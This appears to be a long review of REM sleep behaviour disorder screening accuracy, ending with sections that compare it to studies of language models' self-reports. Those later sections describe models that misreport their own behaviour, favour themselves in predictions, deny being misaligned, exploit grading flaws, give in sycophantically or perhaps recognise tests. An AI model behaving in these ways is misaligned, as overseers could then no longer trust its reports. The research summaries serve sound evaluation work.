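Stiasny-Kolster and colleagues found that their questionnaire separated RBD poorly from epilepsy and sleepwalking. In their review of screening tools, Cesari and colleagues add nightmares and the effects of medication to the things that can be mistaken for RBD.

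The individual answers help to explain the false positives. Four in five of the Czech healthy volunteers said they sometimes had very vivid dreams. Insomnia patients reported disturbed sleep more often than RBD patients, 70 per cent against 49. Questions about violent movements or injuries separated the groups much better. For the five-point threshold, Bušková and colleagues give a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent in their results, but 89 and 62 in their abstract. Both pairs are close to the original study's result against sleep patients.

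Researchers have tried two remedies, raising the threshold and asking about the mimic. In the Italian study, raising the threshold from five points to eight increased specificity from 46 to 78 per cent but reduced sensitivity from 97 to 84 per cent. Skorvanek and colleagues describe a longer questionnaire from Hong Kong, to which a Beijing team added two questions about sleep apnoea. Specificity rose from 83 to 94 per cent, and sensitivity fell by only about one percentage point.

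### The single question, and a test on unselected patients

The single question about acting out dreams did well in its main validation study. Skorvanek and colleagues tested it in 242 patients with isolated RBD and 242 controls, some healthy and others with sleep apnoea, restless legs or another condition. Its sensitivity was 93.8 per cent and its specificity 87.2 per cent. The positive predictive value was 88 per cent, but half the participants had RBD. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the predictive value would have been about 37 per cent if 7.5 per cent of participants had had RBD.

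The setting can lower the specificity as well. *REM sleep behavior disorder was associated with Parkinson's disease* tested the Chinese version on people whom doctors had referred for sleep complaints, and they answered the question before the recording. The wording was also broader, and included shouting and yelling. All 14 people with RBD said yes, but so did eight of the 18 without it, a specificity of 56 per cent.

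A larger study used screening more as a clinic would. In *Low Specificity of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Behavior Disorder Questionnaires* (2023), researchers at two sleep centres approached 400 consecutive patients on their first visit, and 399 took part. Before seeing a sleep expert, the patients answered the ten-item form, the single question and the Innsbruck RBD Inventory, in random order. The researchers invited anyone who screened positive on at least one of the three for an overnight recording.

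At least one questionnaire was positive for 238 patients, or 60 per cent. The recordings confirmed RBD in 30 patients, or 7.5 per cent of the whole group. Across the three questionnaires, sensitivity ranged from 80 to 92 per cent and specificity from 48.1 to 67.4 per cent. Positive results were correct 14.1 to 20.7 per cent of the time, and negative results 94.2 to 98 per cent. The questionnaires performed about equally well.

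The single question's specificity thus fell from 87.2 per cent to no more than 67.4. The Innsbruck inventory's specificity looked even higher against easy controls. *Validity and reliability of the Turkish version of the Innsbruck RBD-9 diagnostic* reports 94.7 per cent for a Turkish version, measured only against healthy people.

According to Cesari and colleagues, specificity reached only about 77 per cent even when a patient had to be positive on all three questionnaires. This rule therefore still flagged about 23 per cent of people without RBD, compared with the 5 to 9 per cent expected if the questionnaires had made independent errors. The errors overlap because someone who kicks during apnoea episodes can truthfully answer yes on every form. Sensitivity under this rule can't exceed 80 per cent, the sensitivity of the least sensitive questionnaire. At a prevalence of 7.5 per cent, no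 more than about 22 per cent of the people flagged would have RBD.

The sensitivity figures may be too high because of the verification bias described earlier. If one questionnaire missed a case and another flagged it, the patient was still invited for a recording. A patient whom all three missed had a recording only if there was another reason for it, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. For the same reason, 7.5 per cent is a minimum for the prevalence.

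### Patients who do not know they have it

Studies of people who come to a clinic because they act out their dreams are weak evidence about people who have never noticed a problem. Halsband, Zapf and colleagues (2018), in *The REM Sleep Behavior Disorder Screening Questionnaire is not Valid...*, tested the ten-item form on both kinds of patient. The form flagged 97 per cent of the 30 people whose doctors had suspected isolated RBD and confirmed it with a recording.

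The other group was 134 people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease, each recorded on two consecutive nights. The recordings showed RBD in 33 of them. The researchers raised the threshold to six points because having Parkinson's disease adds a point to the score. Sensitivity was only 44 per cent, although specificity was 84 per cent, the same as for the controls without Parkinson's. Lowering the threshold to one point would have raised sensitivity to 88 per cent but cut specificity to 22 per cent.

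Halsband and colleagues suggest several reasons. RBD in early Parkinson's disease tends to be milder, with limb jerks and few sounds, while the original validation study included mainly violent cases. Many patients are also unaware of what they do at night. Counting a yes to any of the four items about specific behaviours in sleep as a positive screen worked better, with a sensitivity of 74 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent.

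The patients had also received no information about RBD before they answered. *Diagnostic value of the REM sleep behavior disorder screening questionnaire in Parkinson's disease* (Stiasny-Kolster, Sixel-Doering and colleagues, 2015) found that this can matter a good deal. Skorvanek and colleagues report its results for two groups of Parkinson's patients. Sensitivity was 90 per cent and specificity 87 per cent in the group that had a sleep interview before filling in the form, compared with 68 and 63 per cent in the group that had no interview. The researchers chose the two groups differently, so the interview may not explain the whole gap. But an interview can teach patients which of their experiences count as acting out a dream, and people don't get that help when a questionnaire is sent to thousands of strangers.

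Other studies of Parkinson's patients have had better results. Halsband and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 77 per cent sensitivity and 88 per cent specificity at the six-point threshold. The 44 per cent is the lowest figure in their comparison, but it comes from newly diagnosed patients, who are closer to the people a screening programme would look for.

### Asking the bed partner

The bed partner answers the Mayo Sleep Questionnaire. In *Validation of the Mayo Sleep Questionnaire*, Boeve, Molano and colleagues (2013) compared partners' answers with sleep recordings for 128 people in Minnesota. Their median age was 77, and three quarters were cognitively normal. The main question, about repeatedly acting out dreams, had a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent.

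These are the best results of any questionnaire in an older community group, but only nine people had RBD. A question with a true sensitivity of 72 per cent would still identify all nine about one time in twenty. The sample also included only people who had already had a sleep recording, so it may not represent older people in general. Boeve and colleagues diagnosed RBD from each person's history as well as the recording, so the diagnosis relied on some of the same information as the partner's answer. This could make the two agree more often.

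The partner's answer also loses specificity when the controls are harder to distinguish from cases. Skorvanek and colleagues cite an earlier Mayo study of 176 people, most of them with dementia or milder cognitive problems, in which sensitivity was 98 per cent and specificity 74 per cent. In a group of 75 Parkinson's patients, sensitivity was 90 per cent and specificity 55 per cent. Partners seem to miss few cases, even in Parkinson's disease, where patients answering for themselves can miss many. But a partner who sees kicking can't tell which stage of sleep it comes from.

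### A similar questionnaire where the condition is common

STOP-Bang, a screen for sleep apnoea, has been tested in a group where most people had the condition. It is an eight-item checklist covering snoring, tiredness, pauses in breathing, blood pressure, weight, age, neck size and sex. *STOP-Bang Questionnaire in Patients with Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Behavior Disorder* (Ji and Kang, 2017) reports its use on 65 patients with the disorder at a Korean sleep centre. Recordings showed that 49 of them, or 75 per cent, also had sleep apnoea, defined as at least five interruptions of breathing an hour.

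The checklist flagged 40 of the 49 patients with apnoea and 6 of the 16 without it. A positive result was therefore correct 87 per cent of the time (40 of 46), but a negative result only 53 per cent (10 of 19).

STOP-Bang is no stronger a test than the RBD form. Its likelihood ratio for a positive result is about 2.2, the same as the ten-item RBD form had in 2007 when the comparison group was other sleep patients. The predictive values differ so much because apnoea was ten times as common among Ji and Kang's patients as confirmed RBD was in the two-centre study. In a sleep clinic, a positive RBD questionnaire is usually wrong and a negative one is usually right. Among Ji and Kang's patients, a positive STOP-Bang result was more reliable than a negative one.

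Ji and Kang then repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of apnoea, at least 15 interruptions an hour, which 45 per cent of the patients met. The positive predictive value fell to 51 per cent and the negative predictive value rose to 72 per cent. Specificity also fell, from 62.5 to 36 per cent, because patients with mild apnoea now counted as non-cases. They snore and feel tired much as severe cases do, so they are harder to rule out with a questionnaire than people without apnoea.

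### How accurate is the recording?

All these figures depend on the assumption that the overnight recording gives the correct diagnosis. A scorer has to decide which stretches of the recording are REM sleep, measure the muscle activity in them and interpret the video, and each step can go wrong.

The cut-offs for muscle activity come from small studies. The International RBD Study Group's guideline, by Cesari and colleagues, collects the results for the most common ones. The cut-off of 27 per cent of REM sleep originally separated 30 patients from 30 controls. Across later studies, its sensitivity ranged from 90 to 100 per cent and its specificity from 88 to 100 per cent. Among 100 healthy sleepers, one in ten had activity in more than 26 per cent of REM sleep, so a few healthy people will exceed the cut-off.

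At the low end of those ranges, muscle activity alone would be a poor way to test everyone in a sleep clinic. With a prevalence of 7.5 per cent, only about 38 per cent of people above the cut-off would have RBD. This is one reason a diagnosis also requires dream enactment. Bušková and colleagues found REM sleep without the normal paralysis in ten of their 225 participants without RBD, including three of the 20 healthy volunteers.

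The validation studies for these cut-offs share a weakness with those for the questionnaires. Researchers tested most of the manual scoring methods only on people with little or no sleep apnoea. The guideline suggests that patients with frequent breathing interruptions in REM sleep may need apnoea treatment before anyone can score their muscle activity properly.

The choice of muscle measure can change a questionnaire's apparent accuracy. Skorvanek and colleagues describe a study of 46 Parkinson's patients, 31 of whom had bed partners. The researchers checked the same partners' answers to the Mayo question against two definitions of RBD. Specificity was 64 per cent when they defined RBD by the density of muscle activity, but 36 per cent when they used the atonia index, a computer measure of how quiet the chin muscle is.

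Human scorers add more variation. RBD patients can have unusually slow brain waves, which makes REM sleep harder to recognise and reduces agreement between scorers. Scorers must also judge whether a movement on the video belongs to a dream. In a later review, Cesari and colleagues warn that a busy laboratory may overlook RBD in a patient who came for another reason.

Software such as *RBDtector*, which applies the visual scoring rules automatically, can remove inconsistency between scorers, but it repeats any fault in the rules. Programs that learn their own rules need to be validated on new patients. The guideline describes one that had a sensitivity of 73 per cent and a specificity of 84 per cent in its first study. In a second study, with the same cut-off, it detected only 52 per cent of isolated RBD cases, though its specificity against controls was 97 per cent.

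The evidence is also partly circular. Researchers have checked questionnaires against recordings, and at least one recording measure against people's accounts of their nights, so neither method is an independent way to establish who has a disorder. *Validation of a polysomnographic score for REM sleep behavior disorder* tested a way of scoring recordings on 17 patients with neurodegenerative disorders and 6 controls. To establish who had RBD, a clinician interviewed them, and bed partners rated the severity of the symptoms.

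### One night, and the episode that may not happen

The Study Group's requirement to capture an episode protects against false positives, since chin twitches alone aren't enough for a diagnosis. It could also exclude someone who has the disorder but has no episode that night. Complex behaviour varies a lot between nights, while small jerks and muscle activity seem stable, although few studies have checked.

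The rules have not always made good use of the jerks. Early editions of the sleep medicine handbook listed excessive jerking among the behaviours a recording could document, but later editions dropped it. The Study Group counts a jerk if it looks like part of a dream. Cesari and colleagues' review supports taking small movements seriously. It reports a comparison of 40 patients with isolated RBD and 64 people with other sleep disorders, in which leg movements shorter than two seconds were about five times as frequent in RBD. This measure alone classified 90 per cent of people correctly.

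The guideline allows a provisional diagnosis when results are incomplete, pending further recordings. This applies to someone with a clear history of acting out dreams and abnormal muscle activity but no episode on the night, and to someone with a recorded episode but normal muscle activity. The husband described earlier, who punches at home but lay still in the laboratory, would therefore need another night of recording before clinicians could confirm or exclude RBD under the Study Group's rules.

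### What a "definite" label guarantees

A definite diagnosis of RBD is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire score, but another laboratory with a different cut-off or a stricter reading of the video might disagree about a borderline case.

Confirmed RBD also indicates a much higher risk of later disease. *Definition and diagnosis of Parkinson's disease*, a guideline from the German Society of Neurology, gives it a likelihood ratio of 130 as a sign of early Parkinson's disease. That ratio would raise a person's chance of being in that early stage from 1 per cent to about 57 per cent.

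A diagnosis of isolated REM sleep behavior disorder (RBD) doesn't show when an individual patient will develop Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies. *The Many Faces of REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* (Arnaldi, 2025) found large differences among people with isolated RBD. Those who also met research criteria for the early stage of either disease developed a diagnosable disease at 2.3 times the rate of the others. But the criteria did not predict which of the two diseases a person would get.

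The German guideline notes that some people meet the full criteria for RBD only as their symptoms intensify, so someone whose recording correctly shows no definite RBD this year may still develop it later.

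## Population studies: why most positive screens are not confirmed

Questionnaire surveys find about eight times as much probable RBD as sleep recordings confirm. In *Prevalence of isolated RBD in the city of Catania, Italy*, Cicero, Giuliano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a pooled prevalence of 5.65 per cent for probable RBD (14 studies) and 0.68 per cent for confirmed RBD (five studies).

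Survey estimates of the prevalence of REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) range from 0.6 to 13.6 per cent, partly because researchers use different questionnaires. When one team gave two questionnaires to the same 456 people over 60, the estimated prevalence was 4.6 per cent with one and 7.7 per cent with the other. In studies where a clinician examined the people who screened positive before counting them as cases, the pooled prevalence was 2.1 per cent.

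The accuracy figures from sleep clinics predict a large gap between positive screens and confirmed cases. If 100 people in a population of 10,000 had RBD, the single question, with a sensitivity of 94 per cent and a specificity of 87 per cent, would correctly identify 94 of them and wrongly flag 1,287 others. Only about one positive in 15 would be correct. In total, 13.8 per cent of the population would screen positive, close to the 14.4 per cent who answered yes in Catania.

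### From 1,524 people to four

Medical students visited the offices of 22 family doctors in Catania and put the single question to 1,524 people aged 40 or over. Of these, 220 said yes. Six of them died before the next stage and four had a neurological disease that ruled them out. The researchers could not trace another 29, and 38 refused to continue.

A sleep specialist telephoned the remaining 143 and no longer suspected RBD in 68 of them. The specialist and a movement disorders expert then assessed the other 75, nearly all in person, and questioned the bed partner where there was one. They excluded 39 more, including ten with insomnia, seven who probably had a disorder of non-REM sleep such as sleepwalking, six with restless legs and six with sleep apnoea. Three of the 39 seemed to have RBD, but it was not isolated because they also had Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies.

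That left 36 people with probable RBD, or 2.36 per cent of everyone screened. All 36 were invited to spend a night in the clinic, and 12 accepted. Four of them met the full criteria. Five more had a convincing history and episodes during the recording, but too little muscle activity in REM sleep, so their diagnosis was provisional. The other three had sleep apnoea, restless legs and fragmented sleep.

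Even after two rounds of expert questioning, the recording fully confirmed only a third of the cases it tested, or three quarters if provisional diagnoses count. Cicero and colleagues suspect that recordings miss some real cases in population studies, because people who have never sought help tend to have mild symptoms that don't appear every night. Some of the gap between probable and definite RBD may therefore come from real cases that the recording missed.

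A smaller study in Barcelona showed a similar pattern, according to an abstract in *Oral Presentation* (2025), a collection of conference talks. Of 332 people, 33 screened positive, and 20 of those accepted a sleep recording. The recordings ruled out RBD in 16, so at most four of the 332 had confirmed RBD. Of the 16, ten had sleep apnoea, four had periodic limb movements, and two slept normally, with no other disorder found to explain their answers.

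### Studies that recorded everyone

In *Prevalence and determinants of rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder* (2017), Haba-Rubio, Frauscher and colleagues analysed 1,997 people from a random sample of Lausanne residents. Each person had slept at home for one night with a full set of sensors, regardless of their screening result. Two questionnaire items asked whether they had ever lashed about in their sleep or acted out their dreams, and 368 people said yes to one or both.

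Software then measured the chin muscle activity of these 368 people during REM sleep, and a sleep expert checked the recordings that exceeded the cut-offs to remove false readings from snoring and similar causes. Sixteen recordings were too poor to use. Of the other 352 people, 21 had too much muscle activity, which gives a population prevalence of 1.06 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of the positive screens were confirmed, close to the one in 15 expected from the clinic figures.

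The estimate did not depend much on the definition. When Haba-Rubio and colleagues counted only people who acted out dreams more than once a month, it fell to 0.71 per cent. When they allowed for cases that a chin sensor alone would miss, it rose to 1.14 per cent. Ten of the 21 were women, although most RBD patients at sleep clinics are men. Haba-Rubio and colleagues suggest that more men see a doctor because their episodes are more often violent.

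The 21 diagnoses may include false positives, because diagnosis required a yes on the questionnaire and too much muscle activity but did not require an episode on video. No more than 21 of the 352 people exceeded the cut-offs for muscle activity, so the muscle test's specificity in this group must have been at least 94 per cent. But if it was 97 per cent, about ten of the 21 would not have had RBD.

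The Lausanne study also can't show how many cases the questionnaire missed. The researchers had recordings of the 1,629 people who answered no to both questions, but they did not measure muscle activity in REM sleep for any of them. A person who thrashed every night but was unaware of it would count as healthy.

A Korean team worked in the opposite order. According to Haba-Rubio and colleagues, the team measured muscle tone during REM sleep in 348 people aged 60 and over, then telephoned those with abnormal tone to ask about acting out dreams. This can catch people who would have said no to a general question but remember an episode when a researcher asks directly. The prevalence was 1.15 per cent, almost the same as in Lausanne.

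The agreement is reassuring, but the Korean figure of 1.15 per cent is based on only four cases among 348 people. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.9 per cent, so the Lausanne questions could have missed half the true cases and the two results would still be compatible. The Korean study did not find everyone either, because it counted only people who reported acting out their dreams. Cicero and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some people lose the normal paralysis without clear signs of moving in their sleep.

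Cicero and colleagues say researchers should ideally record the sleep of a random sample of people who screen negative, but would need a very large sample because RBD is so rare.

Bramich and colleagues recorded only people in Tasmania who had screened positive. They argue that leaving out those who screened negative matters little when a condition is rare, because a screen can't miss more cases than exist. This is a fair reason to reassure someone who answers no, but it doesn't show that the screen is sensitive. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, a screen that missed every case would still have a negative predictive value of 99 per cent.

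### When people refuse the second test

The raw figure for confirmed RBD in Catania is 4 out of 1,524, or 0.26 per cent. This counts the 24 people who declined a recording and the 67 who dropped out before the telephone interview as if they had all had normal results.

Cicero and colleagues also give an adjusted figure, which assumes that people who dropped out resembled those who stayed. Of the 143 people who took part in the second stage, 36 had probable RBD. At the same rate, the full 210 would have included about 53. A third of the recordings confirmed RBD, so about 18 of the 53 should have it. That is 1.18 per cent of everyone screened, more than four times the unadjusted estimate.

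The table applies the same reasoning to the other studies.

| | Screened | Positive | Recorded and scored | Confirmed | Confirmed, share of all screened | Share if those who dropped out resembled those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catania | 1,524 | 220 | 12 | 4 | 0.26% | 1.18% |
| Barcelona | 332 | 33 | 20 | at most 4 | at most 1.2% | at most 2.0% |
| Tasmania | 2,891 | 267 | 47 | 21 | 0.73% | 2.2% |
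| Lausanne | 1,981 | 352 | 352 | 21 | 1.06% | 1.06% |

The Lausanne row leaves out the 16 unusable recordings. The Tasmanian row is based on the assumption that nobody rated low risk at interview had RBD, because the researchers did not record that group's sleep.

Neither column is reliable. The adjusted figure for Catania depends on a confirmation rate of 4 out of 12, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent. That corresponds to a prevalence between about 0.3 and 2.3 per cent, a much wider range than the published interval of 0.45 to 1.37 per cent.

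People also don't refuse at random. Those who declined the recording in Catania were nine years older on average than those who accepted. Some thought their movements were harmless and didn't want to spend a night in hospital over them. Others had heard from the researchers that RBD can precede Parkinson's disease and preferred not to find out. The adjustment overstates the prevalence if the first group had milder symptoms, but understates it if the second group had worse ones.

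In Lausanne, 71 per cent of the people invited agreed to a recording, compared with a third in Catania. Those invited in Lausanne could sleep at home, and they were asked to join a general sleep study rather than take a test for a disorder they might already fear they had. Few of them can have accepted or refused because of RBD, so the Lausanne figure is the most trustworthy of the four.

AI evaluators face a similar problem when they have time to investigate only some of the transcripts that a judge flags. But they can choose those transcripts at random, whereas sleep researchers can't get a truly random sample because some people refuse follow-up testing.

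### A step between the questionnaire and the recording

Several teams have tried to increase the share of recordings that confirm RBD by interviewing people first. In Tasmania, 87 of the 267 people who screened positive agreed to a telephone interview, and the researchers reached 85. They rated 35 as high risk, 12 as medium and 38 as low, and recorded the high- and medium-risk groups at home. The recordings confirmed RBD in 21 of the 47, or 45 per cent. Nineteen of the other 26 had sleep apnoea, periodic limb movements or both, and seven had no sleep disorder.

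Bed partners may have made the interviews more useful. A partner contributed to the interview for 17 of the 21 people with confirmed RBD, but only 14 of the 26 without it.

Bramich and colleagues compare their results with those of a German team led by Seger, which printed the single question in newspaper advertisements. The team gave 185 people a structured telephone screening, and a sleep expert chose 124 of them for a recording. The team confirmed RBD in 78 of those 124, or 63 per cent. That rate is ten times the one in Lausanne, but the interview doesn't explain all of the difference. People who recognise themselves in an advertisement about acting out dreams and then telephone a hospital are much more likely to have RBD than people who tick a box in a general survey.

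The German team also built a statistical model from the questionnaire answers and the person's age. Using it in place of the expert would have cut the recordings from 124 to 77 and still found 63 of the 78 cases. The team calculated these figures on the same people it had used to build the model, so the model would probably do less well on new people. The model also picked out 15 people whom the expert had rejected. Nine agreed to a recording, and five of those nine had RBD. An interview can therefore miss real cases, and researchers who never record the people they reject won't find out how many.

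Home recordings make the second test easier to accept. In Tasmania, 91 per cent of those who gave feedback preferred one to a night in hospital. But nobody is there to replace a sensor that comes loose, and people who thrash in their sleep are especially likely to dislodge one. Five of the Tasmanian recordings failed for technical reasons. Two of those participants had completed a second attempt when Bramich and colleagues wrote. Both had RBD, and would have been missed if failed recordings had been counted as negative.

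The newest design uses the questionnaire as one signal among several. PREDICT-PD is a London-based study that looks for people at high risk of Parkinson's disease. In *PREDICT‐PD*, Virameteekul, Waters and colleagues (2026) propose a first phase that people aged 50 and over would complete at home in 20 to 30 minutes. It includes an RBD questionnaire, a keyboard finger-tapping task and a posted smell test. A positive questionnaire qualifies someone for the second phase only if a remote interview supports it. People can also qualify through a poor sense of smell, a high overall risk score, a drop in blood pressure on standing or certain genetic variants. Overnight recordings are only for people who already have a high chance of RBD.

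The proposal includes no new data, but Virameteekul and colleagues estimate the yield. They assume that recordings would confirm about 15 of every 100 positive questionnaires, and that about 10 per cent of confirmed cases develop a neurodegenerative disease each year. In a trial that enrolled 100 people with positive questionnaires, one or two would then develop such a disease each year.

Even a confirmation rate of 15 per cent may be optimistic for a general population. Researchers found a similar rate among new patients at sleep clinics, where 7.5 per cent had RBD. At the Lausanne rate of 6 per cent, about one of the same 100 people would develop disease every 20 months. This strengthens Virameteekul and colleagues' argument for combining several markers before anyone enters a trial.

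### Likelihood ratios for early Parkinson's disease

*MDS Research Criteria for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease*, published by Berg, Postuma and colleagues in 2015, already included the likelihood ratio of 130 that *Definition and diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* gives for confirmed RBD. The criteria set out a method for estimating the chance that someone is in the early stage of Parkinson's disease, before the movement problems that define it. The method starts with a chance based on age, which rises from 0.4 per cent in the early fifties to 4 per cent from 80 onwards, and then applies the likelihood ratio of each further finding. A person whose chance reaches 80 per cent has "probable" prodromal Parkinson's disease, which is unrelated to the use of "probable" in probable RBD.

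The calculation uses a likelihood ratio of 130 when a recording clearly proves RBD, and 2.3 for a positive result on a questionnaire with a specificity above 80 per cent. The 2019 revision kept the first ratio and raised the second to 2.8. A 67-year-old has a starting chance of 2 per cent, which rises to 73 per cent with a confirmed diagnosis of RBD and to between 4 and 6 per cent with a positive questionnaire.

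These ratios measure evidence for Parkinson's disease, not for RBD. Based on the clinic figures, answering yes to the single question multiplies the odds of RBD itself by about seven.

The figure of 130 is less solid than it looks. Berg and colleagues had five long-term studies in which more than 75 per cent of people with confirmed RBD developed a neurodegenerative disease, but none had a control group. So they constructed one on paper:

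- They imagined 10,000 people and assumed that 2 per cent of them, or 200, would develop Parkinson's disease.
- They assumed that 1.15 per cent, or 115, had RBD, the same prevalence as in the Korean study.
- They removed nine people who would develop multiple system atrophy, a different disease. Of the remaining 106 with RBD, 77 would develop Parkinson's disease and 29 would not.
- Sensitivity was therefore 77 out of 200, or 38.5 per cent, and the false-positive rate was 29 out of 9,800, or 0.3 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives 130.

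The assumed prevalence of RBD does not affect the ratio, because halving the prevalence would halve both the 77 and the 29. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed risk of Parkinson's disease. With the same 77 and 29, it would be about 260 at a risk of 1 per cent and about 64 at a risk of 4 per cent. Berg and colleagues say they could not calculate a confidence interval. The ratio applies to people found by screening only if they develop disease as often as the patients in the five studies did.

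The low confirmation rate in population studies largely explains why the questionnaire's likelihood ratio is so much smaller. Suppose that 6 of every 100 people with positive questionnaires have RBD, as in Lausanne, and that each of the six has a 73 per cent chance of early Parkinson's disease. If the other 94 each have the ordinary 2 per cent chance, the average for the whole group is about 6 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, not far above the published 2.3 and 2.8.

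The result of the calculation depends mostly on the recording. In *Prodromal Parkinsonism and Neurodegenerative Risk Stratification in REM Sleep Behavior Disorder*, 74 per cent of 171 RBD patients passed the 80 per cent threshold, compared with 0.3 per cent of controls. Without the ratio for the recording, only 12 per cent of the patients would have passed.

### When researchers count probable cases as cases

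If researchers count every positive questionnaire as a case of RBD, differences between people with and without it will look smaller than they are. Suppose that half of people with RBD have some trait and 10 per cent of everyone else does. In a group of people who screened positive, of whom only 6 per cent have RBD, about 12 per cent will have the trait, which is barely more than the 10 per cent among people without RBD.

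People who screen positive can also differ from those who screen negative in ways that have little to do with RBD. In Tasmania, 31 per cent of people who screened positive took antidepressants regularly, compared with 15 per cent of those who screened negative. Among the people with recordings, however, antidepressant use was no more common in those with confirmed RBD (7 of 21) than in those without it (10 of 25). Researchers who had only the screening results might have concluded that RBD is associated with antidepressant use.

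These numbers are small, and other research does link antidepressants to RBD. In Lausanne, 24 per cent of people with confirmed RBD took them, compared with 5 per cent of those who had answered no to both questions. But the comparison leaves out people who answered yes and did not have RBD, so it can't show whether the drugs are linked to RBD itself or to disturbed sleep in general.

*REM sleep behavior disorder was associated with Parkinson's disease* reports a survey of 19,614 residents of a Shanghai community, which linked Parkinson's disease to a yes on the single question. In the researchers' small clinic test, that question had wrongly flagged nearly half the people without RBD. A yes therefore indicates only probable RBD, a qualification the title omits. The large sample makes the link between the answer and Parkinson's disease more certain, but it doesn't make the answer a better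 sign of RBD.

The errors take a different form in studies of people who already have Parkinson's disease, where RBD is much more common. *The Genetic Basis of Probable REM Sleep Behavior Disorder in Parkinson’s Disease* uses the ten-item questionnaire to decide which patients have probable RBD. If the questionnaire was as accurate in this study as Halsband and colleagues found it to be in newly diagnosed patients, about 47 per cent of the group with probable RBD would truly have it, but so would about 18 per cent of the comparison group. A genetic difference between patients with and without RBD would then appear at less than a third of its true size.

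## Cheap AI screens checked against human labels: self-reports and automated judges

A language model's account of its own behaviour may be as unreliable as a person's account of how they slept. In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how well models' answers about themselves match what they do, and others compared automated judges with human labels. Self-reports mostly matched behaviour poorly. Automated judges did better, but their error rates varied widely with the responses they graded.

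### Asking the model about itself

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the broadest test. It used nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in a task's grading and breaking company policy while acting as an agent. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar measured these rates for six smaller models and three leading ones, then asked each model to predict its own rates.

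When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04, whereas a value close to 1 would mean they could predict which situations they handle badly. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0 per cent of the time in every subject.

Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when the same models predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", and 0.53 when Blandfort and Pawar replaced the predictions with the other models' measured rates. The answers seem to reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave. An evaluator who can't test a new model directly would learn more from tests of similar models than from asking it.

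The answers also leaned in the models' favour. For harmful behaviours, a model's prediction from a description was 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general. A screen should miss few true cases, so a bias in this direction is a problem. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully determine whether the models didn't know how they would behave or deliberately misreported it. Some leading models also behaved so uniformly in the agent tests that there was little to predict, possibly because they recognised the tests.

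Questionnaires do no better, even when they cover chatbot habits instead of human personality. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too readily and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The models also responded to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the five traits the questionnaire measures.

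The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09. Only wordiness correlated noticeably, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance. The correlation for caution, the trait people rated most consistently, was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's own answers put it slightly below average for caution, while the human raters put it almost two standard deviations above.

Earlier studies found similar results. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), self-reported traits matched behaviour about as often as expected by chance for small and mid-sized models, and only sporadically for the largest. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, individual models tended to show less of the matching behaviour for the statements they endorsed more strongly.

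### When the answers do track behaviour

The best result for self-report comes from models whose behaviour had changed drastically. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure computer code. Such narrow training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across all 15 versions, including the originals, self-rated misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

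This is strong evidence that self-reports can carry some information, but the retrained trivia models rated their own misalignment at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 while still scoring 0.43 for harmfulness. The harmfulness scores also came from GPT-4.1 itself, acting as judge.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a sharper failure in another model, Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers trained six versions, each on a different kind of bad advice or code, and asked each whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fit it better. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96 per cent of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet across ten responses to each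 question, these three gave at least one harmful response to 65, 97 and 92 per cent of the questions, respectively.

As a screen, that question would have caught three of the six harmful models. Graded questions worked better. The three models that called themselves aligned still rated their misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. In the GPT-4.1 study, the models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36 on similar questions, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. A low enough threshold would have flagged all six Qwen versions, but with only one unaltered model for comparison, we can't tell how many harmless models it would also flag. These models also hadn't been trained to deny their behaviour. Such training would make detection harder.

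Self-reports can also mislead an auditor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares two ways of getting models to describe a hidden behaviour. With one method, 59 per cent of responses named a distinctive behaviour other than the one the researchers were looking for. With the other, 29 per cent did. All these models had a hidden behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often self-reports would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

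### A validity check for confidence reports

Clinical psychologists check whether questionnaire answers are credible. Long personality tests such as the MMPI-3 include validity scales, which detect people who answer "true" to everything, answer at random or deny every problem. If a validity score exceeds its threshold, the clinician does not interpret the rest of the test.

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, adapted this idea in April 2026 to models' reports of their own confidence, and replaced the paper in November with a corrected version. A model answers a question whose correct answer is known, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The screen looks for three faults:

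- Blanket confidence, when the model keeps at least 95 per cent of its wrong answers.
- Blanket withdrawal, when it withdraws at least half of its right answers.
- Inversion, when it withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones.

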